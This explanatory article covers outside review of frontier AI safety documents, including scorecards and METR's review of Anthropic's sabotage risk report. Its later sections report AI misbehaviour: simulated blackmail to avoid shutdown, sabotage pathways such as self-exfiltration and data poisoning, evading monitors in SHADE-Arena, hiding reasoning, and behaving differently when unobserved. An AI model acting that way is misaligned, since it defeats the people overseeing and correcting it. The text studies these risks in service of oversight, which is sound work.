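# Independent organisations that review frontier AI safety documentation: roles, credibility and government reliance on them

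## What the safety documents claim and what an outside reader can add

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. They publish long documents about the harm their models might do and the precautions they take against it. Outside organisations have started to review these documents critically and publish their opinions, sometimes with access to material that the public never sees. The practice is new, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes it as an experiment because it has no well-established organisations or procedures.

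### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it measures, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model crosses one. The first version of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dates from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), that version tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. Frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union later built on frameworks like it.

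Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It mostly recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained, whereas older versions prescribed levels of protection. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, so somebody has to judge the arguments.

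A system card comes out with a new model and reports that model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a broader risk report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and some that it runs only internally. In it, the company argues how large the catastrophic risk from its activities is and whether the benefits justify it. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and covers four dangers: sabotage by AI models, the automation of research, known chemical or biological weapons, and novel chemical or biological weapons.

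A safety case is a structured argument that uses evidence and stated assumptions to conclude that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The AI field took the term from older industries such as nuclear power. A safety case need not be a separate publication, and a risk report may contain several.

### One claim and its evidence

In the February report, Anthropic said there was a "very low but not negligible" risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to obtain known chemical or biological weapons. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, had shown high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge in tests, but the rating relied on safeguards, especially classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations in real time and block dangerous content.

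To accept that rating, a reader needs evidence that the classifiers recognise dangerous requests and that attackers cannot reliably get round them with jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a safeguard). Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the classifiers, so it also matters how those users are vetted. The classifiers must also be running wherever strangers can reach the models.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) set out the details. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so flagged conversations never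 reached anyone who might have reviewed them.

Anthropic then had one of its models search everything the contractors had typed. Staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that did not come from the company's own teams or deliberate safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still revised its rating for February from very low to low, because the earlier report had not considered the feedback platforms.

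The public could not have found this gap by reading the February report closely. An outside reviewer with the unredacted text could easily have missed it too, because the authors had overlooked the platforms. Finding it required comparing the description of the safeguards with the systems actually running.

### Why public reading is not enough

Some of the evidence is confidential, often for good reason. Anthropic's policy allows redactions to comply with the law, protect intellectual property and personal privacy, and withhold information that people could use to cause harm. For example, a full account of how a bioweapon filter works would also help people evade it. The company undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim for a brief justification, but the public still sees gaps. In the public version of the February report, one appendix is only a heading that marks it as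 redacted.

Under Anthropic's policy, a report is "significantly redacted" if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions. If such a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, the company must get at least one full external review. Anthropic's executives, its board or its oversight trust decide whether a report is significantly redacted.

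In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) read all 186 pages of Anthropic's August report and was moderately reassured, presuming that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Anthropic argues in part of the report that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (roughly, a tendency to act against what their developers intend) that nobody has noticed. Thezvi found several of the claims supporting this argument hard for an outsider to evaluate.

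A reviewer with access to unpublished material has more evidence to work from. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also draws on evidence from an earlier METR review, of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, METR had a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the sabotage report with five passages missing from the public version.

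The company that writes a safety document also has an interest in its conclusion. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy ordinarily decide both whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this sort of arrangement as a structural conflict of interest. A company racing to release a product may press its safety team to narrow the scope of its work or to sign off early. This can happen without dishonesty, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts even without pressure from above. Several of the paper's authors work at METR and other organisations that would get more work if outside checks became normal, which is a reason to read their recommendations with some care. But the diagnosis is hardly controversial, since Anthropic's own policy requires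 its external reviewers to have no financial interest in the company.

The problem gets worse when tests can no longer detect improvements in a model. Anthropic wrote in August that it was less confident than in earlier reports in its assessment of "Model 2", an unreleased internal system, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). With fewer clear measurements, more of the case rests on the company's judgement of its own product.

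Access alone does not solve this. For the August report, Anthropic gave one of its own models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The Next Web reported that the resulting review called the draft largely faithful but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account of an incident it had redacted in full. These criticisms are useful and no public reader could have made them, but they came from the company's own product after 24 minutes of work.

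### Reviewing, evaluating and auditing

A reviewer examines a developer's safety claims and the evidence for them, while an evaluator runs its own tests on models. The same organisation often does both, as METR does, and journalists tend to use the two words interchangeably.

An audit is a more demanding review that applies a set standard, uses non-public evidence and states a level of confidence in the result. Brundage and colleagues propose four such levels for frontier AI. The lowest matches the best of current practice. At the highest, an auditor could rule out that the company was deceiving it about anything important. They think the top two levels are not yet achievable, for technical and organisational reasons.

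Most outside work has fallen well short of an audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that developers commissioned outside checks mainly on narrow technical points, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. It found little evidence that anybody was checking how the companies governed themselves or whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

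In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release, and some people thought it had audited them. METR said it had not audited either model and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. It described the work as research collaborations or informal pilots of what an audit might involve. Confidentiality agreements covered all the work, so METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal agreement that the findings would inform a decision about release.

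METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks), which might have brought out abilities that ordinary prompting missed. It did not have access to the version OpenAI eventually released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged both limits in the GPT-4 system card.

Even this sort of access then became rare. In 2024 critics complained that developers hardly used outside evaluators. METR appeared to have had no special access since the tests of 2023, though many people interested in AI safety assumed that it routinely saw models before release. The critics at first identified only one recent case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an evaluator, a limited arrangement between Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute. They later added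 that Google had given several outside groups some weeks with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn down its safety filters. The developers had a practical objection to the effort involved. Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support from Anthropic itself.

### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, describes three functions of outside assessment from the developers' perspective.

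Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Suppose a company tests whether its model can answer questions about laboratory procedures, because experts think a lack of practical laboratory skill stops most people from making a biological weapon. An assessor might ask whether the questions measure that skill or only general knowledge of microbiology. Confirmation can also mean repeating the company's tests, or checking the whole argument from results to conclusion for weak inferences, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

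Robustness means studying the same safety question with a different method. METR, for example, has its own tasks for measuring whether a model can do AI research by itself, and other outsiders try to break a model's safeguards as an attacker would.

Supplementation means lending the developer skills or staff it lacks. A biosecurity specialist may help design a test, or an experienced hacker may judge whether a model's abilities would make a real attack easier. This work is useful, but somebody else still needs to check the claim because the outsider is helping to produce the evidence.

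Reviewers mostly confirm what safety documents claim, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the limits of this. The documents describe how a safeguard should work, but readers can learn little from them about how it performs in operation. This is true of Anthropic's feedback platforms.

The Forum's account is less helpful on who should set the terms of an assessment. It describes developers engaging assessors when, and as deeply as, they find most useful, and giving them "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access, choose their own criteria and widen the scope if they find something troubling. Both agree that secrets need protection, but they disagree about whether the company under examination should set the terms. An assessor given only the information the company considers necessary will have trouble finding problems the company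 has missed.

### Who does the work, and in what role

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described the organisations involved as few, small and mostly nonprofit. Besides METR, they include Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who use and oversee them. SecureBio works on biological threats and tests whether AI models could add to them. Transluce builds tools for examining how AI systems behave and checks developers' own tests for gaps. Redwood Research works on what it calls AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to defeat them.

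An outside reviewer's simplest role is to check a document. The reviewer receives a risk report, ideally without redactions, questions the people who wrote it and publishes an opinion, as METR (2025) did with a pilot report from Anthropic. The reviewer still relies mainly on what the company has written down.

Embedded reviewers go further, and may spend weeks or months inside a company, working among its staff and systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model come too late for harm that arises while the company is still using the model internally, and that they reveal little about the company's monitoring or its response to warning signs. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, known as evaluation awareness, which can make the results misleading. Apollo was taking steps to become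 an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it was arguing for its own line of work. Still, the fault involving the feedback platforms is one that someone with access to the running systems had a chance of catching.

Outside organisations can also coordinate researchers. A single risk report may cover subjects from virology to computer security, and no small group knows all of them well. Anthropic's policy allows the company to divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, and Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for the same reason. Someone then has to assign the work and combine the findings. An organisation that has seen several developers' internal practices can also compare them and pass on the better ones.

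Some of these groups also advise governments. Apollo Research (2024) said it aimed to help governments and developers understand and address the risks of deceptive AI. For the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, it prepared a demonstration of a language model strategically deceiving its users under pressure. An official who takes such advice relies on the group's competence and on whatever access the developers have chosen to give it.

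## Scorecards made from public documents: the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings

Most readers of a safety document can see only the published version and can't question anyone inside the company. Two nonprofits produce regular scorecards for these readers, mostly from public material. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their overall safety practices. SaferAI, a French group, rates only their safety frameworks.

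### Making the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026, grading nine companies. The institute's staff chose 37 indicators and grouped them into six domains. An indicator is a topic on which they can collect evidence, such as whether outsiders test a model before release, how well a company protects whistleblowers, or how its models perform on published safety benchmarks.

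The staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news reports. In April they had also emailed each company 35 questions about matters companies seldom publish, including their financial ties to outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

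The institute gave all this evidence to a panel of seven academics and governance specialists, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Panellists graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. They used absolute standards, so every company could in principle get an A. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, so the four indicators on safety frameworks together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing. It published many of the panel's comments but kept individual grades confidential.

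### The grades of summer 2026

The overall scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F nothing.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
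| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic owed much of its lead to openness. It was the only company to release both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and a description of how its models should behave. The panel also judged its safety framework the most detailed. Panellists praised the breadth of OpenAI's testing but criticised its leaders' power to overrule the internal group that advises them on safety. It was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against executives' wishes. xAI received a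 failing grade on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images, including images of minors.

Mistral came last. It had no safety framework, and the panel found that its leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the company objected that the Index did not suit how it develops models, which users can download and modify.

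Existential safety, which covers preparations for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, was the weakest domain. The panel found no company with a credible plan for controlling such systems. Panellists also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some of the new policies make a pause depend on what competitors do.

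The Future of Life Institute also reported that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

Small changes in score between editions mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), to a C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. Between the two editions, two panellists left, one joined, and the institute added indicators on military use and serious incidents. xAI's drop from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to dismiss, although some of it may come from xAI's failure to answer the questionnaire, which the index counts as an indicator.

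The institute also campaigns on AI policy. It signed a letter, published by Public Citizen, urging Congress to establish safeguards for AI. The privacy association IAPP reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, was among the listed speakers for a closed briefing of American lawmakers on the dangers of AI. Some of this advocacy affects the grades. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another covers the company's positions on AI safety laws. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, though probably not many, since these two indicators would make up about a thirtieth of the overall grade if panellists weighted all indicators equally.

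### SaferAI's ratings

In its first round, in October 2024, SaferAI scored six companies out of 5, using all their public documents. Anthropic led with 2.2 and xAI got zero, TIME reported. For the July 2025 round, SaferAI assessed only safety frameworks and adopted 65 criteria, each scored from 0 to 100%. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak", according to TIME.

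*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) extended the ratings to twelve companies. Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) again scored highest, followed by the Emirati company G42 (24%), whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%, which means that much of the shortfall came from companies not making commitments that a competitor had already made. These scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ranking again in July 2026.

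The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. For each criterion, researchers look for particular commitments in the text and give a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two colleagues checked every mark for consistency. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind each mark, which makes its judgements easier to dispute than those of the Index's panellists.

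### From a sentence to a score

One of SaferAI's criteria is external audit. It gave 75% to Anthropic, whose framework at the time committed it to "approximately annual" outside reviews of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures had worked. G42 got 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance and outside advice on its tests and safeguards. OpenAI got 50% because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but no audit of whether it followed its framework.

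Anyone can check the quotations, but the marks are more open to argument. On SaferAI's scale, 50% means that important gaps remain, and a reader who thinks an audit should establish whether risks are under control could reasonably give Anthropic 50%. SaferAI was much stricter about G42's *internal* audits, giving them a low mark and arguing that verifying compliance is different from assessing whether safeguards work. The outside advice that G42 promised may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

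The total is a weighted average of the marks. In a scoring sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) that uses SaferAI's criteria, Anthropic got 50% for covering the risks known from the research literature and 10% for explaining why it had excluded others. The two marks count equally, so they average 30%. That average makes up 40% of the score for risk identification, which makes up a quarter of the total. Raising the 10% to 50%, two steps up the scale, would add 2 percentage points to Anthropic's total, the same as the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind in July 2025.

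### Google DeepMind and Meta under both systems

The Future of Life Institute's panel ranked those two companies the other way round that month, giving Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to scope. The Index also counts things outside the framework, such as safety research. Meta's framework describes threats more explicitly and has more detailed commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more optional wording.

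Scope cannot be the whole explanation. In the winter 2025 edition, the panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ for safety frameworks alone, using indicators that follow SaferAI's structure. The Future of Life Institute reported that Meta had clear thresholds but had set the trigger for action too high. SaferAI checks whether a company has defined a threshold, not whether it is set at the right level. A company can therefore score well with SaferAI by clearly stating a rule that the panel considers too weak.

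Google DeepMind objected to both scorecards, telling TIME that its approach to safety "extends well beyond what's captured". SaferAI replies that it cannot credit work that a company does not disclose, and that companies should publicly document the practices in its criteria. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, acknowledged that Google did some good safety research, but said it scored low because its policies contained few solid commitments.

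This reply deals with undisclosed work, but SaferAI also ignores published research and system cards, because a paper may describe something the company did only once. Anthropic, for example, described an open-ended search for flaws in its models in 2022, and an outsider cannot tell from the paper whether the practice continued. The rule is sensible for rating commitments, but it makes a low score weak evidence that a company's actual safety work is poor.

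### What public documents can and cannot reveal

Reading public documents carefully works well for finding what companies have not promised. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study had committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Eight had no process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified.

Comparing versions of a framework can also expose changes that a company has not explained. When Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 of its framework to version 3.0, it replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Under the old version, new testing and revised threat models "will" lead to updates of the safety case, but under the new one the company "may" update it if monitoring makes this seem necessary. xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards in its February 2025 framework but dropped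 the commitment from the August version. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, whereas Anthropic gave extensive public reasons when it abandoned its promise to pause unilaterally. They also note that a company may simplify its public text without changing what it does.

Sometimes public documents are enough to show that a company broke a commitment. xAI had committed to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card). In 2025 Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making the model available to the public. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers wrote to the company, saying it had failed to honour a commitment from an international AI summit and calling this "a troubling breach of trust". Google DeepMind defended its conduct.

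In all these cases, outsiders could compare one public statement with another, or with a visible act. Neither scorecard can show whether a company's description of its internal practices is true. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and the questionnaire has the same problem because the companies write the answers. In July 2026, the institute listed Anthropic's classifiers among the industry's constructive efforts on existential safety, a month before Anthropic disclosed the gap on its contractor platforms.

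### Effects on companies, officials and investors

Some companies improved after low scores. Between SaferAI's first two rounds, xAI's score rose from 0% to 18% and Meta's from 14% to 22%. However, SaferAI had changed its method, and both companies had already promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, so the ratings may have contributed little to these increases.

The link is more direct for the Index's questionnaire. In December 2025 the institute recommended that Meta complete it, and Meta did so for the next edition. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in the same period, though it had already said that it would. These steps were easy for the companies to take. The leading developers moved away from pausing, which could be a much greater burden. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system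 that had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

There is little public evidence that officials or investors act on the scores. SaferAI hopes that both will use them, and Campos presented the first round as a stopgap until governments did their own assessments. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended the Index to business customers for comparing how suppliers govern themselves, but warned that the grades do not certify any model as safe. Officials may take more interest in the wording of frameworks now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear.

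## METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report

In August 2025 Anthropic sent METR an unpublished report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, which gave METR a chance to question a company's account of its internal practices. Both organisations later published much about the exchange, so outsiders can follow most of its steps.

Anthropic wrote the report as practice. Its safety framework at the time required a detailed argument about misaligned models once a model passed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Opus 4 had not passed it, so the company did not need the report to justify using the model. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that they knew of no complete argument of this kind from any other developer.

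### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage as actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excluded harm that people deliberately cause with a model's help. It concluded that the risk from Opus 4 was very low but not negligible, and based much of its argument on three claims about the model.

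One claim was that Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. For example, it still made occasional mistakes in two-digit arithmetic and tried to use software functions that did not exist.

Anthropic also claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or the evidence of its actions on complex tasks, even when told to. In a test called SHADE-Arena, the model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one while another model monitored it for suspicious behaviour. When the monitor could read the reasoning Opus 4 wrote out before acting, Opus 4 never completed the harmful task undetected, because it kept mentioning the task despite clear instructions not to. When the monitor could not read this reasoning, Opus 4 succeeded 26% of the time.

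The remaining claim was that Opus 4 probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic had tested the model with more than a dozen methods, and people had spent hundreds of hours probing it. In extreme simulated situations, it sometimes did alarming things, such as blackmailing people who seemed about to shut it down. But it did so openly, and Anthropic found no sign of a consistent hidden aim.

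Anthropic then applied these claims to nine "pathways", which are actions by a model that could lead to a catastrophe later. For each one, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how hard the most difficult steps would be. It also rated how much reassurance came from the model's apparent lack of motive and from monitoring.

| Pathway | Misbehaviour needed | Lack of motive | Monitoring |
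|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, across many tasks | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting security holes in code for later models to use | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderately frequent and complex | Strong | Moderate |
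| Leaking Anthropic's confidential information | Rare, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself to an outside server and running there | Rare, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unmonitored on Anthropic's own systems | Moderately frequent, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |

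Leaking needs only one simple act, so two arguments against other sabotage plans don't help much here. A model with no lasting bad goals is unlikely to carry out a plan that requires frequent misbehaviour, and a model that is clumsy and bad at hiding things is unlikely to carry out a complex one. Anthropic considered leaking the pathway it had guarded against least well, but also the furthest from a catastrophe. It counted leaks only because it assumes its own success makes AI safer on balance.

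### From the draft to the published review

A few METR employees commented informally on earlier drafts before the formal review began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the full text with its proposed redactions and replacement wording. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic wanted public comments on both the argument and the redactions.

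METR soon received a draft of a parallel review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job includes criticising the company's safety arguments. Anthropic also shared sample data from its tests of Opus 4's behaviour and the internal evidence it had used to decide that the model fell below its threshold for autonomy. It let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

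METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), a talk by the report's lead author. Bowman said the review was "tricky to set up" because it took several attempts to settle what METR should ask for, how to share files and what kind of answers to give.

Near the start, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the company had to confirm or decline to confirm, with a brief explanation. METR had used a similar list when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. The assumptions included the following:

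- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the abilities its safety framework measures.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly in tests, at any stage of training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this.
- The model did not do large amounts of hidden computation between one word and the next.
- Anthropic had no reason to think the model's written reasoning was misleadingly clear or innocent.
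- METR had enough access to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.
- Anthropic was not holding back anything else that researchers would consider essential.

An outsider can't easily test these things. For instance, if a company had trained a model to hide its skill at some task, a low score on that task would mean very little. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees see the completed checklist so they could review what the company had told METR. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

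METR also wanted to interview employees who had not yet seen those answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for knowledgeable volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately for one-to-one interviews. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished its review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, but one interview is a very weak check on a company of that size.

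METR then asked for more detail in five areas, including the accuracy of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic supplied evidence and reported in the public version that one monitor caught half of a set of simulated attacks while wrongly flagging about 0.1% of ordinary internal traffic. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of AI misbehaviour, but decided after talking to Anthropic's researchers that its examples were too unlike the behaviour the monitors were meant to detect.

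METR also asked about early versions of Opus 4 that sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI. Anthropic thought they had probably picked it up from transcripts of its published research, which had ended up in the training data. It gave METR evidence about the problem and its attempts to fix it. When METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it, Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety framework related to sabotage.

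The other two questions were about the computing power behind the model, which METR could not check for itself, and about how training had affected the model's written reasoning.

### The answer that changed

METR wanted to assume that Anthropic had not penalised Opus 4 during training for writing about deception, cheating or other misbehaviour. Such penalties may stop a model from misbehaving, but they may also teach it to misbehave without writing about it. Either way, people monitoring its reasoning would see fewer warning signs. Anthropic's case relied partly on Opus 4 revealing misbehaviour in what it wrote, so it mattered a good deal whether Anthropic had used such penalties.

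In its checklist, Anthropic first indicated that this training pressure had been negligible. METR asked for details. According to METR, Anthropic then investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. The company revised several sections of its report.

In the published version, Anthropic acknowledges that training probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. It also describes "internal miscommunications" on the subject that became clear only when METR asked. Anthropic gave METR further details that it did not publish.

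Anthropic also moved away from this kind of training pressure in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and said that working with METR had accelerated some of the changes. It discussed the issue in the system card for Haiku 4.5. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was still avoiding training on the model's written reasoning.

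This is the best evidence from the exercise that an outside review can improve a safety document. METR found the mistake by asking for the details behind a reassuring word. A reviewer who accepted the first answer would have approved an argument with a doubtful assumption. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to mislead METR, and the interviews might not have caught the mistake, since other employees could have shared the misunderstanding.

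### Ratings and issues

METR assessed each major claim for analytical rigour, adequacy of information and agreement. Analytical rigour covered whether the reasoning supported the claim and whether Anthropic was suitably confident about it. Adequacy of information covered whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily have filled. Agreement was METR's own opinion of the claim and could draw on evidence from elsewhere, so METR could agree with a claim that it thought Anthropic had argued badly.

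METR graded each problem it found as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue created real uncertainty about a claim but did not affect the conclusion, and a critical issue probably did affect it. These grades determined the ratings for rigour and information. A rating of "sufficient" meant there were only minor issues, if any. "Non-critical" meant there was at least one significant issue, and "critical" meant there was a problem serious enough for METR to disagree with the conclusion.

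| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 adds very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
| It is unreliable on very complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It probably has no lasting dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
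| Targeted research sabotage and data poisoning add little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical | Agree |
| The other seven pathways add little risk | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |

METR rated none of the issues it found as critical. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant. Anthropic resolved many of the original issues by revising the report or supplying more information. Some of the 12 issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic dealt with more of the original 23 than the difference in totals suggests.

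In several of the minor issues, METR thought Anthropic's evidence was weaker than Anthropic supposed. Anthropic had treated the fact that jailbreaks still worked on Opus 4 as a sign of its limited ability. METR replied that being easy to trick is almost no evidence of whether a model can carry out complex tasks. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be incompetent, since people would then trust it with less. METR thought such a model might prefer to hide its abilities and wait for a better opportunity.

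One significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. That difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought current models might conceivably manage such sabotage if there were none.

### The main disagreement

METR's other two significant issues both concern Anthropic's argument that a model with bad motives would have to work out how to hide them, and that Opus 4 could not do this without leaving traces in its written reasoning. METR accepted this for complicated schemes, but thought that keeping quiet about a bad motive might be simple enough to do without planning. Training could make it a habit, particularly if the developer had penalised incriminating passages, as Anthropic now acknowledged it had to some extent. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning and said that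 Anthropic's tests might not reveal it.

The same applies to evaluation awareness. Anthropic had found clear written signs that Opus 4 suspected a test in about 5% of the conversations it examined, and the model's behaviour did not change much in those cases. These findings are reassuring only if the model usually writes down its suspicions. METR thought the model might learn to recognise tests without writing about them, in which case Anthropic had put too much trust in its tests of the model's goals.

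One of Anthropic's own experiments gives this worry some support. Researchers told Opus 4 to misbehave at least once, but never when somebody was checking, and prevented it from reasoning in writing. The checked cases used recognisable test questions, while the unchecked ones used messages from real users. In the longest version, Opus 4 succeeded in 75.3% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic noted that the two kinds of message were easy to tell apart, but still found the improvement concerning. Without these clues, Opus 4 failed every time in the longer versions.

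To look for concealed cheating, Anthropic compared how often its classifiers flagged cheating when given only the model's reasoning and code comments and when given everything. Anthropic expected the first rate to fall faster if the model were learning to hide its cheating, but the two rates moved together. METR was not convinced, because it was unclear how the rates should move if a model were learning to hide its cheating.

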